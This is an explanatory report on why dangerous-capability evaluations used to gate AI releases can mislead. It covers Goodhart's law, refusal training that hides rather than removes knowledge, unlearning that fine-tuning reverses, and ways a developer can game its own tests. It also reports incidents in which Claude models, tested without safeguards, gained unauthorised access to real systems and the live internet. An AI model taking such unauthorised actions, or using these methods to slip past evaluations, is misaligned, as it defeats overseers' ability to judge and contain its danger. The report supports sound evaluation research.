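The corrections for noise assume that a score means the same thing for a new model as it did for older ones. Testers validate a danger score by comparing it with better evidence, such as laboratory trials, for models they already have. If the new model differs from all of those in some way that matters, its score can be misleading however many times they repeat the test, a problem known as the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

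*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in AI alignment, compares regressional effects to interpolation (estimating between known points) and extremal effects to extrapolation (estimating beyond them). Regressional effects seem easier to correct because the usual rules of probability apply. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal effects into two forms, model insufficiency and change in regime.

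### Model insufficiency

The "model" in this phrase is the statistical rule that links test scores to danger. This rule is usually a simplification that works well enough for the cases observed so far. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of fitting a simple curve to data when the more complicated terms are small in the observed range but may be large outside it.

Suppose four earlier AI models scored 10, 20, 30 and 40 on a test, and trials put their true danger at 5.5, 12, 19.5 and 28, on a scale where 50 or more is dangerous. The best straight line through these points is

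danger = 0.75 × score − 2.5,

which is never wrong by more than half a point. The line reaches 50 at a score of 70, so the gatekeeper sets the threshold there. But suppose the true relationship is

danger = 0.5 × score + 0.005 × score².

True danger then reaches 50 at a score of about 62. A model that scores 69 passes with a predicted danger of 49, but its true danger is 58.

The curve could equally bend the other way. If the trials had given 9.5, 18, 25.5 and 32, the best line would be 0.75 × score + 2.5, which fits just as closely and puts the threshold at about 63. If the true relationship is score − 0.005 × score², danger reaches 50 only at a perfect score of 100, and every model that scores between 64 and 99 causes a false alarm. Evaluators could not detect either mistake from the four data points.

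Evaluation gates are especially prone to this problem because the threshold marks a level of danger that, with luck, no earlier model has reached. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has few or no dangerous models to validate the test on, and has to extrapolate. A safety buffer relies on extrapolation too. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that developers look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, but that both might arise at the same time. They argue that nobody can yet predict how large the gap between the two will be, or whether there will be one.

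### Change in regime

In a change of regime, the rule may be exactly right for the models that testers have observed, but a different rule applies elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant write the simplest case as

G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a.

Their example is the relationship between wind speed and height, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. In the formula, the value of the metric determines which rule applies. At an evaluation gate, the rule is more likely to depend on some other feature of the model, such as whether it can use tools, so different rules can apply to two models with the same score.

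Suppose a biology quiz has a threshold of 50. The quiz tracks danger well among chatbots that answer from memory, because a user can get only what the chatbot has memorized. Developers then start building agents that can search the literature, run software and check their own work. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | How it takes the quiz | Score | True danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
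| Chatbot A | From memory | 30 | 30 | Correct pass |
| Chatbot B | From memory | 60 | 60 | Correct fail |
| Agent C | From memory | 40 | 65 | False pass |
| Agent D | With web search | 80 | 40 | False alarm |

Agent C remembers little but can find what it needs, so the quiz understates its danger. If the testers respond by allowing web search, Agent D gets a high score because most of the answers are online. But a novice with a search engine could find those answers too, so Agent D adds much less danger than its score suggests.

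Barnett and Thiergart explain that a model's failure on a test is evidence of safety only if success on the test is necessary for success at the dangerous task. A chatbot had to remember the answers to be useful to an attacker, but an agent doesn't. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify assuming that success on the test is necessary for human misuse, if testers understand the possible routes to harm as well as attackers do. They see no clear way to justify the same assumption for AI systems acting on their own, which might find routes that no human would use.

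Quiz scores can become a poor guide to what a model can do in long autonomous work, even if the model has no new knowledge. A model that gets 95% of quiz questions right looks similar to one that gets 99% right. But if they get each step of a 50-step job right at those same rates, and any mistake ruins the job, the first model completes it 8% of the time and the second 61%. If the first model learns to notice and repair its mistakes, it may do far better than 8% with the same quiz score.

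Even a test of long tasks can mislead when many agents work together. METR measures an AI agent's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, because many workers could share them. That makes sense as a measure of difficulty, but an attacker whose job divides this way needs only many copies of a model with a one-hour horizon. A threshold of, say, 100 hours would not stop that model. On a job that requires close cooperation, a team of agents might instead do worse than their individual scores suggest. METR's tasks involve no interaction with other agents, and METR thinks coordination probably makes tasks harder, as Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*.

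Scores also transfer poorly between kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) reported that time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

### Written biology tests and laboratory work

In a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with language models completed the core steps for producing a virus no more often than novices with only the internet, which shows how far a model's written test scores can be from its practical usefulness. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the two groups, and the models had no safety classifiers. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came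 from.

The core steps were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Hong and colleagues had selected the models partly because of their good results on written biology tests.

The models in the trial may still have helped participants. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, but the actual rates were much lower, which left only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. They also succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

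Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Experts write biology benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Participants also may not have used the models well: 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. But participants who used the models more did not always succeed, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Some laboratory skills are probably easier to learn by watching.

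For mid-2025 models and untrained novices, a high score on a written biology test probably overstated the danger in the laboratory. A gate built on such tests would have tended towards false alarms. That would make a pass more trustworthy only as long as the skills in the written test remain necessary for causing harm. If a gatekeeper discounted high written scores because of this trial, the discount would be a rule learned from mid-2025 models and inexperienced users, so it could fail in the same way as the line in the first example.

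Early signs suggest that the relationship depends on who is using the model and for what. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of computer-based tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. The review also suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

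Automation could remove some of the need for manual skill. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three kinds of biology task that also require software skills, including writing code for liquid-handling robots. Every agent did better than the median human expert on all three. In three laboratory experiments, scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high ran on a robot and assembled DNA with the expected sequences. The experiments did not involve a novice trying to make a weapon, but they show that a model's written output can produce a physical result with much less of the manual work that troubled the novices in 2025.

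Developers still use written exercises to inform releases. The AI company Reflection describes one in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, and the plans were checked for 14 elements that a successful protocol would need. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, despite a small sample and a significant outlier. A trial that small can miss a substantial effect. The exercise also did not capture laboratory skill, troubleshooting or access to materials, as Reflection acknowledges, so the company would need to know how well such plans predict success in a laboratory. It is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

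### Saturation

A test is saturated when models reach the top of its scale. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This method requires some tasks that the model cannot do (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR's best estimate of about 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

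METR's tasks limit how long a time horizon it can measure reliably. In March, METR (2026) noted that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that reasonable alternative curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. On 8 May 2026, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

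Suppose a rule blocks the release of any model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more, but the test works only up to 16 hours. A model at the test's ceiling might have a true horizon of 20 hours or 100, so the test cannot rule out danger. Lowering the threshold to 16 hours would make the result clear, but it would also block every strong model, including those that pose little danger. Whoever decides on release has to block all of these models or rely on other grounds, which in practice usually means expert judgement.

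In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's tasks were saturated only at a 50% success rate, with plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. This is a good reason not to infer that a model can do such work reliably. It is less reassuring for a release decision, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may not need a reliable model. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in four attempts is about 94%.

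METR has since raised its test's ceiling. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November and reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Such tasks leave room for models to improve, but they are hard to score automatically, so the measurement depends partly on human judgement.

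A score near the top does not prove that a model is dangerous, either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that topped its index of general capability.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how a decision can depend on judgement. The threshold is reached when the company's AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its models had not reached it, and invited METR to check. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks on the question and estimated that, as of October, progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up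 to Anthropic's use of its own AI. The range extends well to either side of a doubling, and Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

### Very low scores from strong models

At the other end of the scale, a generally strong model may get a very low danger score. Such scores may be common in the validation data, but usually among weak models, since the skills that make a model dangerous overlap with those that make it useful. A gate based only on the danger score therefore won't detect that the combination of strong general ability and a low danger score is new.

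A low score may have a good explanation, such as the developer having removed dangerous knowledge from the training data or trained the model to refuse. But the test may also not have worked. METR reports that its own test runs often need restarting because the software breaks or the tasks need fixing, and its staff check whether each model had enough computing budget to finish.

Suppose the true danger of strong models is normally distributed, with a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 10. In 95% of tests, the score equals the true danger plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. In the other 5%, an unnoticed failure makes the score independent of the model's danger, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10.

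| Danger score | Chance that the test broke | Best estimate of true danger |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Less than 0.1% | 57 |
| 45 | 1% | 49 |
| 35 | 41% | 51 |
| 25 | 97% | 64 |

As scores fall from 55 to 45, the estimated danger falls too. Below 45, a lower score is increasingly a sign that the test is broken, and the best estimate of danger starts to rise. The gatekeeper can learn almost nothing about the model from a score of 25, but that score would pass by the widest margin in the table.

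A stricter threshold does little to help when the test is broken. Out of 1,000 strong models, 135 would pass by scoring below 50, and 50 of those would have had a broken test. If the gatekeeper lowered the threshold to 30, only 43 would pass, but 42 of them would have had a broken test. The lower threshold protects against ordinary noise, so it removes nearly all the passing models whose tests worked, but it still lets through most of those whose tests were broken.

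### Heavy-tailed errors

Several mathematical results on Goodhart's law concern rare but very large errors. If errors are normally distributed, an error of three standard deviations or more in a given direction happens about once in 740 cases, and one of six or more about once in a billion. In some heavy-tailed distributions, however, doubling the size of an error only cuts its probability to a quarter.

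El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of strong optimisation depends on the tail of the error. They distinguished a weak form of the law, in which increasing the metric further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, added a benign form and allowed the error to depend on the goal.

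They write the metric as M = G + ξ, where ξ is the error, and ask how the average of G among cases with M above a level m changes as m rises towards its limit. In the benign form, the average keeps rising to its maximum, even though G and M become uncorrelated among the selected cases. In the weak form, the average stays below some level short of the maximum. In the strong form, it falls to the minimum.

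If the goal and the error are both normal and independent, the result is benign. For large m, the average of G is approximately

m × (variance of G) / (variance of G + variance of ξ),

with G and ξ measured from their means. The fraction is k, the real share of the variance in the earlier example of a noisy test, so half of an extreme result would still be real when k is 0.5.

If the error instead has a heavier tail than the goal, the most favourable scores come mostly from error, because a huge error is much more likely than a huge value of the goal. If the two are independent, this produces the weak form. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which large errors tend to go with low values of the goal. The average of G is then approximately (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. If b is 3, doubling m cuts the average of G to a quarter.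 A lighter tail makes the average fall faster, the reverse of what happens under independence, so the link between goal and error can matter as much as the tail.

At an evaluation gate, G is safety and ξ is the amount by which the test understates danger. The strong form would correspond to a test that has its largest errors on the most dangerous models. A quiz that doesn't measure what the best agents can do might be such a test.

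These results concern increasingly extreme selection, whereas a pass line stays fixed. The broken-test example can stand in for a heavy tail, although strictly speaking its errors do not have one. With a threshold of 50, broken tests account for 37% of passes. If a developer instead tested 100 strong models and released the one with the lowest danger score, that model would have had a broken test about 99% of the time. A developer that tests one finished model against a fixed pass line is therefore much less exposed than one that searches many candidates for the safest-looking result. But 37% is still high, even though the fault affects only one test in twenty.

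In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the mathematics, arguing that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Their argument is about training, which applies far more optimisation pressure than a single pass line does, so it does not show that a gate will fail in this way. Whether heavy tails are a serious problem for dangerous-capability tests depends on how often those tests are badly wrong. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of this question for metrics in general. For dangerous-capability tests, such a study would need cases in which a model passed and somebody later found out how dangerous it was.

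## What happens when a model is changed in response to its test results?

After a model fails a dangerous-capability test, its developer usually changes it and runs the test again. The developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, remove dangerous material from the training data, or put a filter in front of the finished product. These changes can reduce the score much more than they reduce the danger. In the causal form of Goodhart's law, a score that was a good guide while people only observed it stops being one when somebody acts to change it.

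Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of windmills. A model of wind speeds helps a planner decide where to build, but building many windmills in one place changes the wind there, which makes the model wrong. They point out that this can happen even when nobody is uncertain or misunderstands how the system works. A longer test therefore doesn't fix this problem, just as it doesn't fix weak elicitation. Retesting a finished model, or choosing among several, cannot cause this problem because neither changes a model.

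In 2018 Garrabrant said he had no good AI example of the causal form of Goodhart's law. Evaluation gates seem to be one. Developers routinely change a model between tests, and if they keep both versions, they can check whether the danger fell along with the score.

### Three places to intervene

One of the three forms of causal effect that Manheim and Garrabrant describe is the shared cause intervention, in which somebody acts on a third thing that drives both the metric and the goal. Their example is a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Differences in those skills were one reason the same pupils did well on two different tests, so after the training a pupil's mark on one test is a poorer guide to their mark on the other. In a release decision, the shared cause might be the virology papers in the training data, which help a model both to answer test questions and to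 assist an attacker. Filtering them out lowers both the score and the danger.

Some simple arithmetic shows what the gatekeeper loses. Suppose

score = X + e and danger = X + f,

where X is what a model learned from those papers, e is everything else that affects the score, such as skill at guessing, and f is everything else that affects the danger, such as skill at finding information online. If the three vary independently between models, with standard deviations of 10, 5 and 5, the correlation between score and danger is 100/125, or 0.8. Now suppose every developer filters so thoroughly that X has the same low value for all models. The correlation drops to zero. All the models are less dangerous than before, which is a real gain, but the differences that remain between them come from f, and the score reflects only e. The quiz can no longer pick out the most dangerous filtered model.

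An intermediary intervention acts on a step between the goal and the metric. A model's knowledge affects its score only if the model answers the questions, so blocking the answers breaks the link between the two. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how this affected outside tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering, and kept flagged prompts from reaching the model. Most evaluators then got a refusal. In Anthropic's own apps, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log, so an evaluator who overlooked the log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. If classifiers caught every question in a test, a model that knew 80% of the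 answers would score the same as one that knew 10%.

In the third form, metric manipulation, someone sets the metric without affecting anything else, as when a teacher changes the marks. A developer would do this by training a model to refuse the 200 questions on the test and nothing else. An honest team could do it by accident. The test questions may be the team's best examples of dangerous requests, so it adds them to the refusal training, and the model learns to recognise them. According to the newspaper Business Standard, Anthropic warns that a model may score well on a safety test by recognising questions from its training data, and recommends new and varied test data to reduce the risk.

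### A worked example

Suppose a model can correctly answer 80% of the questions on a test and always complies with requests, so its danger score is 80, above the threshold of 50. The developer then trains it to refuse requests phrased like those in the test, and it complies with only 25% of them. If the refusals are unrelated to which questions the model can answer, its score falls to 0.80 × 25, or 20, and it passes.

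The developer then tests the model on held-out questions, which ask for the same information in different words and were not used in training. The model complies with 90% of these and scores 0.80 × 90, or 72. Training lowered the test score by 60 points but the held-out score by only 8, so about 13% of the apparent improvement carried over to the held-out questions.

A score of 20 may understate the danger even when the questions are worded exactly as in the test. If each attempt has an independent 75% chance of being refused, someone who asks each question four times will get past the refusals at least once on 68% of the questions, since 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68. That raises the score to about 55, which is over the threshold.

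Other changes could have produced the same pass. The table compares three of them, again with invented numbers. The last column is the score after someone removes the model's refusals, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of examples).

| Change to the model | Score on the test | Score on reworded questions | Score with refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 | 80 |
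| It refuses the test's wording | 20 | 72 | 80 |
| It refuses the same requests in any wording | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| It loses most of the knowledge | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A gatekeeper who saw only the test score could not tell which change the developer had made.

### Do current methods remove a capability or hide it?

Refusal training mostly leaves knowledge in place. In a case study in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested what four models knew about potentially dangerous chemistry, using multiple-choice questions mild enough not to set off safety filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that somebody building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with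 fewer than 15%, but it answered only about 45% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. A release decision based on compliance alone would have treated o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro alike. These models are old, but companies still separate knowledge from compliance in the products they sell. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, explains that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and differ only in that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity.

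Refusals and similar safeguards are also easy to remove from an open-weight model, one whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reviewed earlier attempts to make such models resist tampering and found that at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning could consistently undo them. To explain this, they quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who wrote that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and creates the illusion that they have changed.

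Unlearning methods try to make a trained model forget particular facts while keeping the rest. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested five such methods on a version of Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters. After unlearning, the model answered 0% of the questions about the target facts correctly. When the researchers retrained it on 10% or 30% of those facts, it regained much of its knowledge of the others. The retraining had not included those other facts, so the model had presumably kept them all along. In most cases, some of the knowledge returned even after harmless retraining.

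This design matters because recovering a "forgotten" fact is good evidence that the model still had it only if the attack could not have supplied it. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it. It also reports that one kind of attack cannot reliably audit these methods, because it replaces ordinary words with specially optimised inputs that may contribute to the answer themselves.

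Research in 2026 still treats the problem as unsolved. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), which is about toxic language, takes it as established that a little fine-tuning can reverse unlearning, even with data almost unrelated to the forgotten material. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a more durable method, but tests it mainly against retraining and leaves other attacks, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), to future work. It also warns that developers may mistake unlearning for a complete guarantee of safety.

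The best results come from never teaching the model the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models scored at about chance on biothreat questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still substantially resisted learning the material, for more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not give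 the filtered models the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

Filtering removed knowledge from the models but not their ability to use information from elsewhere. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on a separate set of 1,000 biothreat questions. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. This is an example of the shared cause problem, because a filtered model would get the same low score on a closed-book quiz whether or not its users could connect it to a library of dangerous papers. The researchers add that the extra danger is probably limited where people could find the same information themselves with a search tool.

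The filter and the test were also not fully independent. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model draw up the blocklist from 24,453 documents that came from the same benchmark they used to measure success, so both could have missed a dangerous subject that the benchmark neglects. They did address other weaknesses of the benchmark. For instance, always picking the longest answer gets 46% of its questions right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. But they acknowledge that the benchmark measures knowledge related to biological risk and does not directly measure the ability to cause harm. Their models were also far smaller than those that leading companies test before deciding on release.

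### When a lower score is a real improvement

A gate is meant to make developers reduce the danger of their models, and a developer that improves its safeguards after a model fails the test is doing what the gatekeeper wants. It may therefore seem perverse to count mitigation as a failure of the gate.

A chatbot that reliably refuses to help with weapons is less dangerous to the public than one that helps, even if both know the same chemistry. But a lower score after refusal training is not evidence that the capability is gone, or that the refusals will hold outside the test. If refusals lower the score on a dangerous-capability test, it has become partly a test of safeguards, and usually a poor one, because nobody designed its questions to get past them.

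Whether a reduction is real also depends on who might misuse the model and how they access it. Refusals that work however a request is worded protect against a member of the public who can only send prompts to the company's servers, but give almost no protection against somebody who has the weights and can fine-tune the refusals away.

A developer can check for each kind of cosmetic improvement separately. Held-out questions with new wording show whether the model has only learned to recognise the test, especially if some of them unfold over a long conversation. Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse shows how much of the drop in its score came from refusals. To check whether unlearning worked, the developer can retrain the model on some of the facts it was meant to forget and ask about the others. The developer can also compare how quickly the model relearns the material with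 how quickly a similar model learns it for the first time. Faster relearning suggests that some of the knowledge survived. Giving the model documents and search tools shows whether missing knowledge still limits what it can do.

If a model fails one of these checks, the change made to it was probably partly cosmetic. Passing them is weaker evidence that the change was real, because each check covers only the attacks that somebody thought to try.

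### Reporting results before and after mitigation

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish two sets of results. The first comes from a version of the model that refuses nothing, and estimates the harm that could follow if the safeguards fail or someone steals the weights. The second comes from the model with its safeguards, and estimates the harm an attacker could do using that version. They also explain how the two results together bear on the decision to release the model.

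| Without mitigations | With mitigations | Conclusion of Bowen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Refuses consistently | Probably safe to release, even with open weights |
| No dangerous capability found | Often complies | May be safe now, but later models will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous capability found | Refuses consistently | May be safe on the company's servers, with restrictions; unsafe with open weights |
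| Dangerous capability found | Often complies | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

A gatekeeper with only the second set could not tell a harmless model that refuses from a dangerous one that refuses, and only the harmless one would be safe to release with open weights. A gatekeeper with only the first set would not know whether a dangerous model's safeguards work. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that both sets give only a lower bound on the possible harm, because testers may not bring out everything the model can do and cannot try every jailbreak.

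The "before" version does not always exist. Developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, and then have to build a version without refusals for the test. Filtering the training data is harder to deal with, because it happens before there is a model to test. A true comparison would need a second model trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues could afford that for models of 6.9 billion parameters, but for a frontier model it would mean paying twice for the most expensive part of development.

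Testing without safeguards can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off their cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and a mistake in the setup of an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5, also without cyber safeguards, took unauthorised actions on the live internet. These incidents are a reason to improve containment, which makes testing without safeguards more demanding. They don't make results with safeguards any more informative about capability.

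Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, covers tests of propensity (how a model tends to respond) rather than of specific capabilities. Such tests help the company decide whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards it needs. Anthropic advises against judging safety by refusal rates alone. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score excellently on refusals but fail people in a crisis, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details that would enable harm. It therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

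Measuring both would expose one crude way to pass a gate. A model that refuses anything containing the word "virus" would do very well on a test made up only of dangerous questions, but it would also refuse harmless questions that use the word. Adding harmless questions would not expose the narrower fault in the worked example, where the model refuses the right requests but only in familiar wording. Anthropic's advice to test whole conversations is more useful there. Business Standard reports that its simulated users respond to what the model says, and that the model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point. Anthropic also separates observational tests, which examine how a model behaves, from causal tests, which assess whether a particular change altered that behaviour. A developer that runs the same test before and after refusal training is making a causal claim about the training,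 and needs evidence that the model's behaviour also changed outside the test.

### Fixing one failure at a time

A release test can become less reliable as a team steadily improves the model. This is a more likely problem than training the model on the test's exact questions, which few honest teams would knowingly do.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a sensible routine that carries this risk, because tests built to measure a newly found problem become targets for the people fixing it. When the company finds that a model misbehaves in some way, it often builds a fixed set of tasks to measure the problem, then uses them to compare models and test mitigations. OpenAI also has AI agents search for new kinds of misbehaviour, and turns gaps that they find into further fixed tests.

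Suppose a model complies with 80% of dangerous requests, both in the known tests and outside them. In each round, the team fixes half of the remaining failures on those tests. The fixes generalise a little, so compliance with other dangerous requests falls by a tenth each time.

| Rounds of fixes | Compliance on known tests | Compliance on other requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 72% |
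| 2 | 20% | 65% |
| 3 | 10% | 58% |
| 4 | 5% | 52% |

If the threshold is 50%, the model passes after one round, when it still complies with 72% of other requests. This happens even though every round makes the model safer and nobody has done anything wrong. A team that kept going would get general compliance below 50% in the fifth round, but it couldn't tell from the known tests when that happened, because the model would fail almost none of them by then. The size of the gap between the two columns depends on how well the fixes generalise. If they generalised perfectly, the columns would be identical and the known tests would still be a good measure of general compliance.

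OpenAI has some evidence that its fixed tests keep part of their value. In a study of how models respond to warnings, models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, though rates of good behaviour differed between the two settings. This supports using the tests to rank models. A pass line needs more evidence because it also depends on the level of the score.

The first time a team uses held-out questions, they measure how far its fixes generalise. If the team then studies the failures and trains against them, those questions become known tests too, and the team needs new ones to measure generalisation again. Another approach is to keep searching for new failures. The search can adapt after every repair, so a team cannot pass by training against a fixed set of questions. Anthropic, for example, has built an automated system to find jailbreaks that get past its biological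 weapons classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company itself compared the system's findings with those of outsiders whom it had rewarded for finding jailbreaks between April and September 2026, and concluded in October that it had met its goal of matching or exceeding them.

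## How could a developer game its own release tests, and what does the record show?

Noise, unfamiliar kinds of model and narrow fixes can mislead a developer that wants accurate results. A strategic developer, which wants to pass however dangerous its model is, can exploit the same weaknesses. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. The developer doesn't have to falsify anything, because its own staff usually choose how to run the tests and outsiders mostly see only what it publishes.

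### Campbell's law and the cobra effect

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial effects according to whether the regulator offers an incentive. Without one, an agent pursues goals that the regulator doesn't know about, or doesn't worry about enough, and does so knowing which metric the regulator will use. They link this case to Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's argument that the more a society bases decisions on a quantitative indicator, the more people will corrupt the indicator and distort whatever it is used to monitor.

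In one model of Campbell's law, the agent favours cases where its own goal multiplied by the metric's error is high. Suppose a developer has four checkpoints, each with a true danger of 60, and the limit for release is 50. Two would earn $9 million each and two would earn $3 million each. In each pair, the test understates one checkpoint's danger by 12 points and overstates the other's by 12, giving scores of 48 and 72. Earnings and error are unrelated across the four. But earnings in millions multiplied by points of understatement is highest, at 108, for the $9 million checkpoint that scores 48, so the developer submits that one and it passes.

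To do this, the developer has to know roughly how wrong each checkpoint's official score is. That requires a better estimate of the checkpoint's danger, perhaps from a private test with stronger elicitation. Weak elicitation doesn't require this knowledge, because it lowers every score.

The cobra effect starts with an incentive. The regulator rewards a good score, so the agent's goal becomes

new goal = old goal + M,

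where M is the regulator's metric. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call a normal cobra effect, the agent finds another cause of the metric, one that the regulator overlooked because nobody observed it or because it never varied, and changes it. Elicitation effort fits this description well. Researchers who validate a test may try equally hard with every model, so effort makes no difference to their comparisons. Once release depends on the score, the developer has a reason to try less hard. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects, for example by testing a dozen checkpoints and submitting the one with the lowest danger score.

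When a company runs its own release tests, the reward comes from customers and investors, who pay only if the model ships, and it is less clear who the regulator is. *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, a forum note, argues that Manheim and Garrabrant's account of adversarial effects is incomplete and focuses far too much on an agent facing a regulator. That criticism seems fair for release decisions, because a company's evaluators, product team and leaders may want different things, and competition from other companies affects which goals each of them can realistically pursue.

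### What a developer controls

Suppose a model has a true capability of 70 and the threshold is 50. If the developer's elicitation recovers only 70% of that capability, the model scores 49 and passes. It would also pass if the elicitation recovered anything less than about 71%.

An evaluator could lower a model's score substantially through choices that are each defensible on their own. If weak prompts, missing tools, a short time limit and a small number of attempts each cut the model's measured capability by a tenth, together they leave 0.9⁴, or 66%, of it, and the score is 46.

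Elicitation is one of several things that a developer usually decides for itself.

| What the developer decides | How the decision can favour a pass | Why an honest developer might decide the same |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | Basic prompts, few attempts, no tools | Cost, time or security rules |
| Version tested | A weaker checkpoint, or one that refuses the questions | The final version isn't ready |
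| Timing | Tests before the last round of training, or before better tools exist | A fixed launch date |
| What it reports | Leaves out the worst results or the reasoning | Details could help attackers |
| The threshold | Sets it high, words it vaguely or changes it later | New evidence about what is dangerous |

A developer can get a favourable decision from an accurate score through its choices about reporting and the threshold. If a company never said what score would be dangerous, it could correctly measure a capability at 70, publish the score, and conclude that the model is safe.

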